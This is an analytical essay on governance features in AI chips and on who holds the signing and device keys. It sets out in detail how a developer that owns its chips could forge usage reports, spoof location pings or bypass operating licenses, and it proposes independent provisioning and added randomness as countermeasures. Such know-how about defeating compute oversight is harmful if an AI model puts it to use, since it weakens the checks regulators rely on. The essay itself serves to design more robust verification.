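# Who holds the keys when an AI developer's own chips carry governance features

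## The chips, the keys and the question of who holds them

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind AI models, and companies install them in data centers by the tens of thousands. Frontier AI systems need so many of them that governments and researchers now see the chips as a way to check or limit what developers do. A governance feature is a function in or beside an AI chip that lets someone other than the chip's user learn or limit what it does. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes features that check which country a chip is in, report how much computing it has done, or slow or stop it if it lacks a license.

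Most of the political interest in chip governance features comes from concern about smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Some researchers also see a use for the features in treaties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list security features inside chips as one of six ways rival states could check each other's large-scale AI work. Much of this is still only proposed. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still listed the chip that needs an operating license as a proposal, though simpler versions of the technology exist.

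All these features depend on messages to or from the chip and on secret keys that prove where the messages came from, so whoever holds the keys can determine whether a feature is trustworthy or worthless.

### How a chip backs up its report

A chip with one governance feature might count its hours of use and report the total each month to a verifier, an outside party such as a regulator or another state that wants to check a claim. If the chip ran for 612 hours in November, its report would contain only a serial number, the month and the figure 612. Anyone could type that, so the verifier needs a reason to believe the report came from that chip.

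A key pair is two long numbers with a mathematical link between them, one secret and one public. The chip feeds its report and the secret number into a formula to get a signature, a string of digits that fits only that report and that key. Anyone with the public number can check the fit, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret number from the public one. If someone changes 612 to 312 in the report after the chip signs it, the check fails. The secret number in this example is the device key. Each chip has its own, and in a good design no software can read it.

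A valid signature shows that something with the device key produced the report, but not that the count of 612 is correct. The count comes from firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls its basic functions. A version that skipped every second hour would count 306, and the signature on that report would also be valid. The verifier therefore has to know which firmware was running. A hash helps with this. It is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the firmware produces a completely different fingerprint.

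In secure boot, the maker fixes a public key in the silicon and keeps the matching secret key, called the firmware signing key. Each time the chip starts, a small piece of unchangeable code hashes the firmware, checks the maker's signature on it, and halts if the signature is missing or wrong. In longer start-up sequences, each piece of code checks the next before handing over control. An operator who writes the half-counting version of the firmware cannot run it because it lacks the maker's signature.

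The chip reports the result to an outside verifier through attestation. The report contains the 612 hours, a hash of the running firmware, and a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The chip signs the report with its device key. The verifier accepts the 612 hours if the signature is valid under the public key, that key belongs to a genuine chip, and the hash matches the reference value for the approved firmware. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on identity for AI systems, explains that this lets a verifier establish what is running, and on which machine, without trusting any of the software above the hardware.

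The hardware still has to be trusted. The device key, the first code to run and the first hash are all in one small block, the root of trust, which nothing else on the machine can check. If the block hashes one file and runs another, no later step will reveal the mismatch. Such blocks are now standard engineering. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes one for processors including TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), the AI chips Google designs for itself. The block measures its own code and signs the measurements with a key unique to the device.

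### Three powers over the report

Anyone who knows a chip's device key can forge a report from it without having the chip. They can type "306 hours" on a laptop, copy in the approved firmware hash, and sign the report with the key, and it will pass every check. People who know the key often learned it when it was created. If a factory computer generated the key and loaded it into the chip, whoever ran that computer could have kept a copy.

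Whoever holds the firmware signing key can sign firmware that undercounts, so that the real chip produces a false figure without anyone extracting the device key. New firmware has a new hash, so a verifier who compares hashes will notice a change, but they would have to study the code to learn what the change does.

Someone also has to keep the two lists that attestation relies on, one of genuine chips' public keys and one of reference values. Whoever controls these lists can decide which reports count as genuine. They could approve the undercounting firmware, or leave ten thousand chips off the list of those that must report. Omitting chips requires no false report, which is one reason Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as separate from checking what a developer has declared.

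Knowing the device keys is the most dangerous of these powers, because it is enough by itself to deceive a verifier. A dishonest firmware signer still has to get past whoever keeps the reference values, and a dishonest keeper of the lists misleads only the people who rely on them. So giving the lists to a regulator adds very little protection if the developer knows the device keys.

Operating licenses add one more secret, the key that signs them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents through signed compute licenses, concludes that whoever holds this key is the governance authority, and calls its custody "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". The same applies to custody of the other keys.

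### Sold chips and self-operated fleets

When a developer buys its chips from another company, it usually doesn't hold the keys. Suppose it buys the hour-counting chip from Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. Nvidia would typically arrange for the device keys and sign the firmware, and either Nvidia or a regulator would keep the lists. The developer has the chip in its building and perhaps a motive to report 306 hours, but without a key it would have to attack the hardware to do so. The attack may well succeed, since CNAS warns that makers do not usually design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. But attacking each chip takes skill and money, and can leave marks.

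Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification to keep chips out of restricted countries.

A chip seller has its own interests. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a pending US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Still, a seller that would rather avoid a duty is a smaller problem than one whose own use of the chips is in question.

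A self-operated fleet is in that position because one company both designs the AI chips and runs them. Google designs TPUs, installs them in its own data centers and develops its Gemini models there. If TPUs carried the hour counter and Google kept the ordinary arrangement, Google would control the device keys, the firmware signing key and the lists. The result would be self-attestation, in which the company that produces the signed reports also controls the keys and judges the reports. Google could turn 612 into 306 without breaking any protections, by signing a new firmware version and adding its hash to the reference values the same afternoon. Every check would still pass. A verifier from a rival state has to plan for this possibility, however unlikely it thinks it is.

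Google Cloud's published security design is meant to stop rogue staff with physical access, rogue staff with logins, and outsiders who break in. It requires several people to approve sensitive actions, which is a good defense against a rogue employee. The design does not list a decision by the company itself as a threat, and a cloud provider writing for its customers had little reason to include one.

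The literature on chip governance has also focused mostly on the buyer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, finds a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and the kind governance would need, which it defines by resistance to states with physical access to the chip. Better tamper-proofing would help close that gap, but it would not protect against a designer who knows the circuit's weak point. Baker and colleagues do list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and when a developer operates a fleet of its own chips, the supplier is also the company being checked.

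### How much computing this concerns

Google is by far the largest case. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia data center chip), or roughly 25% of the world's AI compute. TPUs, which Google designs itself, supply almost 4 million of those (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), or about a fifth of all AI compute.

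The numbers are estimates for the end of 2025, based on company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' work. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by their rated arithmetic speed, which ignores differences in memory and software. An error of ten or twenty percent would not change the overall pattern.

Amazon has its Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's chips have overtaken Nvidia's as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Meta and Microsoft have their own chip programs, which Epoch AI leaves out of its count because they produce far fewer chips than Google's and Amazon's. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. The chip is for OpenAI's internal use, according to *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* (Roach, 2026), but OpenAI plans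 to place it with data center partners, so other companies may run the buildings that house it.

Until recently, only Google operated TPUs, the chips it designs. It first delivered them to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* names Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as one of the buyers and also describes sales through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Meta was serving models on TPUs by October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle will be the first rival cloud provider to offer TPUs, starting in 2027, according to Hale (2026) in *'The next generation of AI will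 require a diverse range of compute'*.

These placements are mildly good news for the question of who holds the keys. When another company runs the TPUs, Google is in roughly the same position as Nvidia after a sale, holding keys to machines that someone else uses. Google presumably still signs the firmware, since Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described the product on a call as hardware, system software and compilers "assembled as a system" (Haranas 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). But Google is less independent of the user than Nvidia is when it sells to an unrelated buyer. TechSpot reports that Google has guaranteed $3.2 billion of the financing for Lake Mariner, a site in western New York whose developers plan to rent thousands of TPUs to Anthropic. With that much money at risk, Google is an awkward choice to vouch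 for the customer's hours of chip use.

Renting chips through Google's own cloud changes less, because Google still owns and operates the machines. The customer decides what to run, but a verifier who wants to check the customer has to go through Google.

Google is no longer the only company that operates TPUs, but Ghoshal reports that it keeps most of them for internal use or for its cloud. Ghoshal quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as saying that the first priority is to allocate what the company needs "to compete at the frontier". The TPUs Google still operates include the ones a verifier would most want to count independently.

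### Whether any developer has announced such features

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have announced a usage meter, location check or operating license that would let outsiders check its own chips.

Google has come closest in hardware, though its feature serves a different purpose. In November it introduced TPU 8tx, which adds confidential computing to protect data and model weights even while the chip is processing them (Williams, 2026, *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*). The chip is intended for banks and health services. Confidential computing hides a user's work from others, whereas a governance feature reveals or limits it, but both need a root of trust and attestation. The system uses host processors from AMD rather than Google's own Axion chips, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own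 Axion chips*. Users therefore have to trust AMD as well as Google.

In a 2025 talk covered in The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, proposed stronger measures: kill switches in AI clusters, sensors in the silicon to detect unusual patterns of computing, and secure enclaves that enforce policy on the chip. He was worried about devious AI models and wanted developers to be able to stop their own systems, which they could do while holding every key themselves.

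The US proposal that is furthest along would not require a developer to put security mechanisms on its own chips at home, either. Congress is negotiating that proposal, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which would require security mechanisms on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. That wording might cover a TPU that Google ships to one of its own sites abroad, but it would not cover one that Google installs in the United States.

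## What usage metering, location checks and operating licenses need from a chip

The Chip Security Act deals only with where chips are. Other proposals go further, and most of them are versions of a usage meter, a location check or an operating license. All three rely on signatures. For a meter or location check, the chip signs something for an outsider, whereas a license is something an outsider signs for the chip.

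| Feature | What goes in | What gets signed, and with which key | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage meter | The chip's count of its own work, plus a random number from the verifier | The count, with the chip's device key | A signed total |
| Location check | A random number from a server at a known place | The random number, with the chip's device key | A signed reply, which the server times |
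| Operating license | A request from the chip for more time or more work | The permission, with the license issuer's key | A chip that keeps running, or else slows or stops |

Someone with copies of a chip's device keys can fake a meter reading or a location check, but can't forge an operating license if a regulator created the license key and never shared it. A dishonest designer would then have to build the chip to work the same with or without a valid license.

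### Counting the work

The hours in the earlier example are a crude measure, because a chip can be on for an hour and do almost nothing. Most proposed meters count arithmetic operations, which is also the unit lawmakers use. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Suppose the chip that ran for 612 hours in November averaged 400 trillion operations a second. Its count for the month would be 612 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 8.8 × 10²⁰. About 11,000 chips working at that pace would together reach the EU threshold in the same month, so the verifier has to add up the counts from the whole fleet.

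The cheapest meter would reuse counters that chips already have. Nvidia's H100 keeps running totals of its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power use, according to an analysis by the research organization RAND that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on. The meter could put these totals into a signed report, and with some extra logic the chip could also enforce a maximum. The survey rates this design the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging. In a self-operated fleet, the developer signs that firmware and could halve this count as easily as the 612 hours.

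James Petrie's design works like a prepaid electricity meter. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When it runs out, the block makes its piece of logic produce errors, and the chip is useless until a new signed allowance arrives.

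The chip in this design doesn't need to report anything, because the verifier knows how much work it has authorized and can treat that amount as the upper limit on usage. The blocks contain only a public key, in read-only memory, so they hold no secret to copy. They are spread across the chip's surface with no sealed enclosure, but an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them.

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a design called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), which adds a separate security processor. This processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out. It counts the operations and signs the totals. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. A developer could also use a complete count to prove that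 no operations went to a secret training run, by showing that its declared jobs account for all of them.

One enclosure is easier to harden than 10,000 exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. All the chip's traffic has to pass through the security processor, and the published work doesn't yet establish how much that would slow the chip down.

For a self-operated fleet, the separate processor looks like the most promising of these designs, because a company other than the AI chip's maker could manufacture the meter. Petrie and colleagues recommend building it from open-source designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which outsiders can read. The developer would still decide how its own chip connected to the processor, and work sent over a single undeclared link that bypassed the processor would go uncounted.

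None of these mechanisms is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades each one as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. On-chip metering is graded as in need of research and development, which means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The survey also cites a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. That adds up to at least five and a half years. A company that runs its own fleet might complete the second stage faster, since it decides what goes into its next generation of chips and when to retire the last one.

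In the meantime, the survey suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where it assumes companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. When a company operates its own chips, I expect adapted counters to add little to what a regulator could learn from the company's own monthly spreadsheet.

### Timing a reply

A location check relies on the fact that signals can't travel faster than light. A verifier sets up landmark servers, which are ordinary computers at known places. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its device key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the time taken. As AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the time gives the greatest possible distance between the server and the chip. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and often don't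 get through data center walls.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore pings a chip that its owner has registered in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the responder is within 1,000 km of the server. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

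Much of the delay comes from switches, detours in the cable and the time the chip takes to compute the signature. These can only make the responder look farther away than it is, so a slow reply is inconclusive. A 30-millisecond reply places the chip within 3,000 km, which means it could be in Johor on a bad connection or in Shenzhen on a good one. A cautious verifier would also allow for microwave links, which carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, and would set the limit for a 10-millisecond reply at 1,500 km. Using several landmark servers narrows the possible locations, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

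*Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, presents location checks as a way to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. It estimates that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports demonstrations of location checks on H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version as near-term, though a version with strong tamper resistance still needs research.

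A ping puts an upper limit on the distance to whatever holds the device key, so someone with a copy of the key can fake the chip's location. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves a cheap computer in Johor to answer the pings. If the computer only forwards them, the replies arrive late, because signals can't travel to Shenzhen and back faster than light. But if it has the device key, it can sign the replies itself, and the verifier in Singapore receives a prompt, valid answer while the chip is some 2,600 km away.

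Two papers differ on how likely the key is to be copied. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes it as "unextractable", but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract it. They propose recognizing each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

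That disagreement is about attackers who start with a finished chip. A company that designed the chip may have had a chance to copy the key at the factory. Suppose a treaty requires Google to keep 50,000 TPUs at a declared site in Iowa, and a verifier puts a landmark server next door. If Google had kept copies of the device keys, a rack of ordinary servers in Iowa could sign replies for all 50,000 while the TPUs trained a model elsewhere. Every reply would arrive within a millisecond or two. Hardware fingerprints might expose this, but only if an outsider had measured the chips first, because Google could supply false measurements.

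### Who should run the ping servers

An inspector who visited the Iowa site would notice that 50,000 TPUs were missing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends using pings to generate leads and physical inspections to follow them up.

The report's three researchers considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three, told Tavenner that only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

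CSET is still unenthusiastic about location checks. It calls their cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is more guarded than the estimate of under $1 million, and expects them to give investigators some leads and smugglers some extra expense. It also concludes that their shortcomings have received too little attention. These findings concern smuggling, where the cheat is a buyer or a middleman. The cost comparison in particular has little bearing on a fleet whose owner might know the keys, because a ping that the owner can forge would not detect the owner's cheating, whatever it cost.

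CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. This recommendation carries over well to Google's own chips. If Google ran those servers for its own fleet, it could falsify the results without the device keys by entering "2 milliseconds" beside every serial number. An outside operator prevents this and can vouch for the clock, but it can't tell whether a valid signature came from a TPU or from a copy of its key.

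CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to report any that turn up elsewhere. It names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates. Designers are a reasonable choice for chips they have sold, but a designer that uses its own chips would be reporting on itself.

### Permission that expires

An operating license is a short signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. To request one, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the issuer. The issuer puts that number and the new allowance into the license and signs it with its license key. The chip then checks the signature against a public key in its silicon. It also confirms that the random number is the one it sent, which stops the operator from using the same license twice.

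The hardware for this is small. In Petrie's design, the circuit that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, and the source of random numbers takes about 70 transistors. To detect when a license has run out, the chip also needs a clock that the operator can't set back if the license has an expiry date, or a counter that the operator can't reset if it covers a quantity of work. At November's pace, an allowance of 10²¹ operations would last the example chip about five weeks.

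When a license runs out, Petrie's blocks make the chip unusable, while a RAND proposal for "offline licensing" would cut it to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. RAND compares the proposal to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features in processors customers already own. Even at 1% performance, with every license expired, Google's TPUs, equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, would retain the power of nearly 40,000 H100s. On paper, that is enough to pass the EU's training compute threshold in about nine days, although splitting one training run across millions of slowed chips would be very awkward.

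The survey groups a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues with other proposals for a regulator to issue the licenses and renew them periodically. Petrie and colleagues would require approval from all or most of a group of governments. The survey's account of the RAND scheme covers the penalty and the precedent but not the issuer. When a developer operates its own fleet, the choice of issuer matters most, because a developer with the license key could keep renewing its own permission.

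If a regulator, rather than the developer, holds the key for operating licenses, the developer is in a weaker position than it would be with usage metering or location checks. The regulator can generate the secret itself, and no chip or factory needs a copy. It can also add up the licenses it has issued to calculate the most work the fleet could do, without relying on the developer's reports.

The ceiling holds only if the chips enforce it. The designer chooses which public key goes into the silicon and could add a second one of its own. If firmware does the check, the designer could sign a version that skips it. A check in fixed circuitry is better because the designer would have to build any bypass into the hardware, where an inspector has some chance of finding it. Inspection would not reveal a copied device key, however, because copying leaves no trace in the chip.

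The survey rates licensing as near-term where it builds on existing commercial security hardware, but as needing research where it must withstand a state with physical access to the chips. It rates remote shutdown as politically speculative because many states would refuse to let a foreign authority switch off their chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

US lawmakers have chosen the least intrusive of these features, and it is optional. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and a House committee later approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June to the House defense bill, sets out a later version in full.

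Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The mechanism could be outside the chip. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, as would pings from a trusted landmark server, periodic assurances from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or another method that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

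The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, so an operating license that stops a chip goes well beyond its requirements. It also does not require usage metering, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

The bill's terms have also softened. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the main requirement, half as long as the current version allows. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to report chips whose location companies can't confirm, whereas in Huizenga's version the rule "may include" that duty.

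The company assurance option matters most for companies that operate their own chips. It is open to US-headquartered companies that keep continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of their chips, which nearly describes Google running TPUs in its own data center abroad. If Commerce accepted its certification, Google could comply by submitting periodic written statements, without a signed report from any chip. That is a defensible rule against smuggling, since Google has little reason to smuggle its own TPUs, but it would not help a verifier who doubted Google itself.

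The Act is not yet law. In July, it was due to go into a package of changes to the Senate defense bill, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished as *Tech* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed and that Congress expected to release the combined bill within days. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for chips shipped abroad, which suggests that companies would still have alternatives to pings.

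Huizenga's version also lets Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Every verifier needs a list of chips, and the record would be a useful start, though it would not include TPUs that Google keeps in the United States.

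## How a chip gets its identity key at the factory

Google could fake the 50,000 TPUs in Iowa only if it knew their device keys, which chips get in a factory step called provisioning. Google has published a step-by-step account of provisioning for Titan, a small security chip that serves as the root of trust in its data centers. Titan is separate from the TPU, but Google can pair it with machine learning accelerators, and the account is a reasonable guide to how the company might provision keys for a governance feature.

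### The room, the Scribe and the registry

Before a chip reaches its designer, a foundry usually makes it on a silicon wafer with many others, and an assembly and test contractor cuts up the wafer and packages and tests the chips. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan chips get their keys in a secure room at the assembly and test contractor's site. The room has a camera in each corner and a door that should open only in an emergency, and nobody is inside while the machines work.

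An outsider could install its own cameras and put a counter on the hatch where the chips enter. These would show how many chips went in and whether anyone touched the equipment, but not what data passed over the wires.

A robotic handler presses each new chip onto a bed of metal pins, which connect it to a device Google calls the Scribe. The Scribe is a Titan chip covered in epoxy with unique markings that would show tampering. It starts the new chip and sends it the provisioning firmware, and the new chip checks Google's signature on the firmware before running it. An outsider could photograph the markings and compare them on later visits to confirm that the Scribe was the same one. The outsider could also read the provisioning firmware and record the hash of what the Scribe actually sent. Together, these checks would prove that the chip received a program with no instruction to export its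 secret. Reading the source code alone would prove less, because Google could sign a second version and have the Scribe send that instead.

The firmware then burns a number from the chip's random number generator into fuses, tiny links on the chip that change permanently. The chip derives all its later keys, including the device key, from this number. Google states that the Scribe does not have it. No outsider can witness this step, because the number is never supposed to leave the chip.

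Next, the chip calculates its public key and puts it into a record. It authenticates the record with a class key, a secret that is part of the circuit design and so is the same in every chip of that type. The Scribe then signs the record with its own key and sends it to a registry, a Google database. When a server with a Titan chip later joins Google's network, Google's systems look up the chip's public key in the registry.

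An outsider could do the most good at the recording step, by connecting its own signing device beside the Scribe, countersigning each record and keeping a copy. If the verifier accepted only countersigned keys, Google could not add keys to the list afterwards, and it could not delete a chip's entry without creating a mismatch between the two copies.

Countersigning would also make it harder to register chips that don't exist. Google designed the circuit, so it can know the class key. It could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, write a record for it and have a Scribe in another building sign it. The registry would then list a chip that had never existed, and Google would hold its device key without having copied anything. An outsider would prevent this by countersigning only when a real chip was on the pins.

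The Scribe's signing key also needs protection. Google registers each Scribe at an in-person ceremony that requires several keyholders. The Scribe holds its key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and it must fetch an encrypted copy from Google each time it starts, so a stolen Scribe would be useless. An outsider at the ceremony could record which Scribe received which key. If Google needed the outsider's consent to register a Scribe, the outsider could also stop Google from registering extra ones elsewhere.

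Some companies already let outsiders do parts of this. Apple runs some of its AI service, Private Cloud Compute, on servers that it operates itself and that are built around its own chips. Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes a 2024 passage in which Apple described taking high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, then checking the servers again when they reach the data center, with an unaffiliated observer monitoring the process. Apple has since commissioned an independent examination of its provisioning controls, but an auditor that Apple hires to reassure its customers is less independent than one a regulator would choose.

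In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware the service uses, to which entries can be added but never deleted. Google can therefore accept an outsider keeping its own list of Google's machines. But those machines use Nvidia GPUs, and Apple lists only the machines that serve Apple. A regulator would need the same kind of ledger for the TPUs that Google uses itself.

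### When the designer can predict the secret

Even if an outsider did all of this, Google could still know every key if the random number generator that produced the secrets was rigged. Suppose the designer hid a master number in the generator, which then made each chip's secret by hashing the master number together with the chip's serial number. The secrets would pass any statistical test for randomness. The designer could recompute them all years later from a list of serial numbers, even though the cameras had recorded no fault in the procedure and the Scribe had never held a copy.

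A random number generator can also be predictable by accident. If a faulty one could produce only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different secrets, a computer testing a million per second could try them all in about 72 minutes and match the results to the public keys in the registry. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) calls faulty randomness a common failure in low-cost devices and describes a design bug in Infineon's security chips that left millions of laptops, electronic passports and other devices with critical vulnerabilities. Infineon did not intend the bug, but a designer who wanted a weak generator could try to disguise it as a similar mistake.

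Outsiders can at least read some designs. OpenTitan, developed by Google and outside partners, is an open-source design for a complete security chip. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced the first production run. FeedBagel's *OpenTitan Open Source Silicon Root of Trust Now Shipping in Chromebooks* reports that the chips, made by Nuvoton, now ship in Chromebooks. Caliptra is a smaller open-source root of trust built into a larger chip, such as a processor or an AI accelerator. Google Cloud says it uses Caliptra, among other projects, for roots of trust within its silicon, and OpenTitan, among others, for Titan.

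Both projects make it harder to get a hidden master number past reviewers, but a published design does not prove what is in the finished chip. The CHIPS Alliance specification *Caliptra* also excludes analog circuits, foundry integration and factory testing. Hardware random number generators usually draw on analog noise, so the noise source, the part that matters most here, could lie outside the open design.

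### Adding randomness from a second party

A verifier that can't trust the chip's random number can contribute one of its own. Caliptra's specification allows three ways of making the number in the fuses, which it calls the unique device secret. The chip can generate the number itself, an outside machine can generate it and send it to the chip, or the factory can combine a number from the chip with one from outside.

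The combined method looks best for a self-operated fleet. The chip hashes its own number together with one from the verifier, so working out the result requires knowing both. A designer who had rigged the chip's generator would know the chip's number but couldn't forge reports without the verifier's. Neither the verifier nor a thief who stole its files could forge them, because they wouldn't know the chip's number.

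One practical difficulty is getting the verifier's number to the chip without Google seeing it. Encrypting the number would not help, because the chip would need a key to decrypt it, and that key would come from the same rigged generator. The verifier would have to connect its own device directly to the chip's pins, with none of Google's equipment in between.

A dishonest chip could also ignore the verifier's number. The verifier sees only the public key, so if the chip hashes the two numbers, the verifier can't tell whether its own number was used. Dauterman and colleagues, who worked at Stanford and Google, solved a version of this problem for the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites.

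In a simplified version of the protocol, the chip picks a secret number *x* and sends the verifier its public counterpart, *X*. The verifier then sends the chip a random number *y*, whose public counterpart is *Y*. The chip adopts *x* + *y* as its secret key, and the matching public key is *X* + *Y*. The verifier never learns *x*, but it can calculate *X* + *Y* for itself, so it will notice if the chip registers any other key. The chip has to send *X* before it receives *y*, because otherwise it could choose *x* to cancel out *y*.

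This would stop a designer from loading keys that it already knew. A chip built to leak its key could still do so later, for example by hiding a few bits of it in the random part of each signature. Dauterman and colleagues prevented this by having the second party help make every signature, which increased the login time on their USB device from 23 to 57 milliseconds. That delay would not matter for a monthly usage report, but it would be too long for a location check, because a signal can travel 3,400 km and back in the extra 34 milliseconds. A data center chip would presumably be much faster than a USB device, though.

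Their protection covers only the login messages, not other channels such as the timing of replies. Google controls every cable attached to the chip in its own data center, so a TPU designed to give up its key could do so through a debugging pin, no matter how much randomness went into the key. Added randomness protects well against copied and predictable keys, but not against a flaw hidden elsewhere in the design.

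Caliptra also lets a chip's owner add randomness, which the specification calls field entropy, by filling 32 bytes of blank fuses after delivery. The chip mixes the new bytes with its factory secret to derive a new identity, and the owner records the new public key. This protects the owner from anyone who copied the factory secret before the chip arrived.

When a developer runs its own chips, though, the owner is the company being checked, so a verifier would have to fill the fuses instead. CHIPS Alliance's protection assumes the attacker can't fully impersonate the chip during this first setup, but Google could do so in its own building by answering from a computer that held the factory secret. An inspector would therefore have to stand at the rack and connect to each chip directly. That would be slow, but it could also work for chips Google has already installed, if they contain Caliptra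 and their fuses are still blank.

### Who should run the provisioning room

The developer, the foundry, the assembly and test contractor, or an independent body could operate the equipment that enrolls the chips.

| Provisioner | Independence | Jurisdiction | Added cost | Added target for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Usually its home country | None | None |
| Foundry | Paid by the developer, but has many other customers | The foundry's country | A secure room at the foundry | Could hold data on several companies' chips |
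| Assembly and test contractor | Paid by the developer, and often easier to replace | Often a third country | Small if it already has a secure room | Similar to the foundry |
| Independent body | Good, if the verifier or a treaty pays it | Open to negotiation | Staff and equipment at each site | One more set of keys and records |

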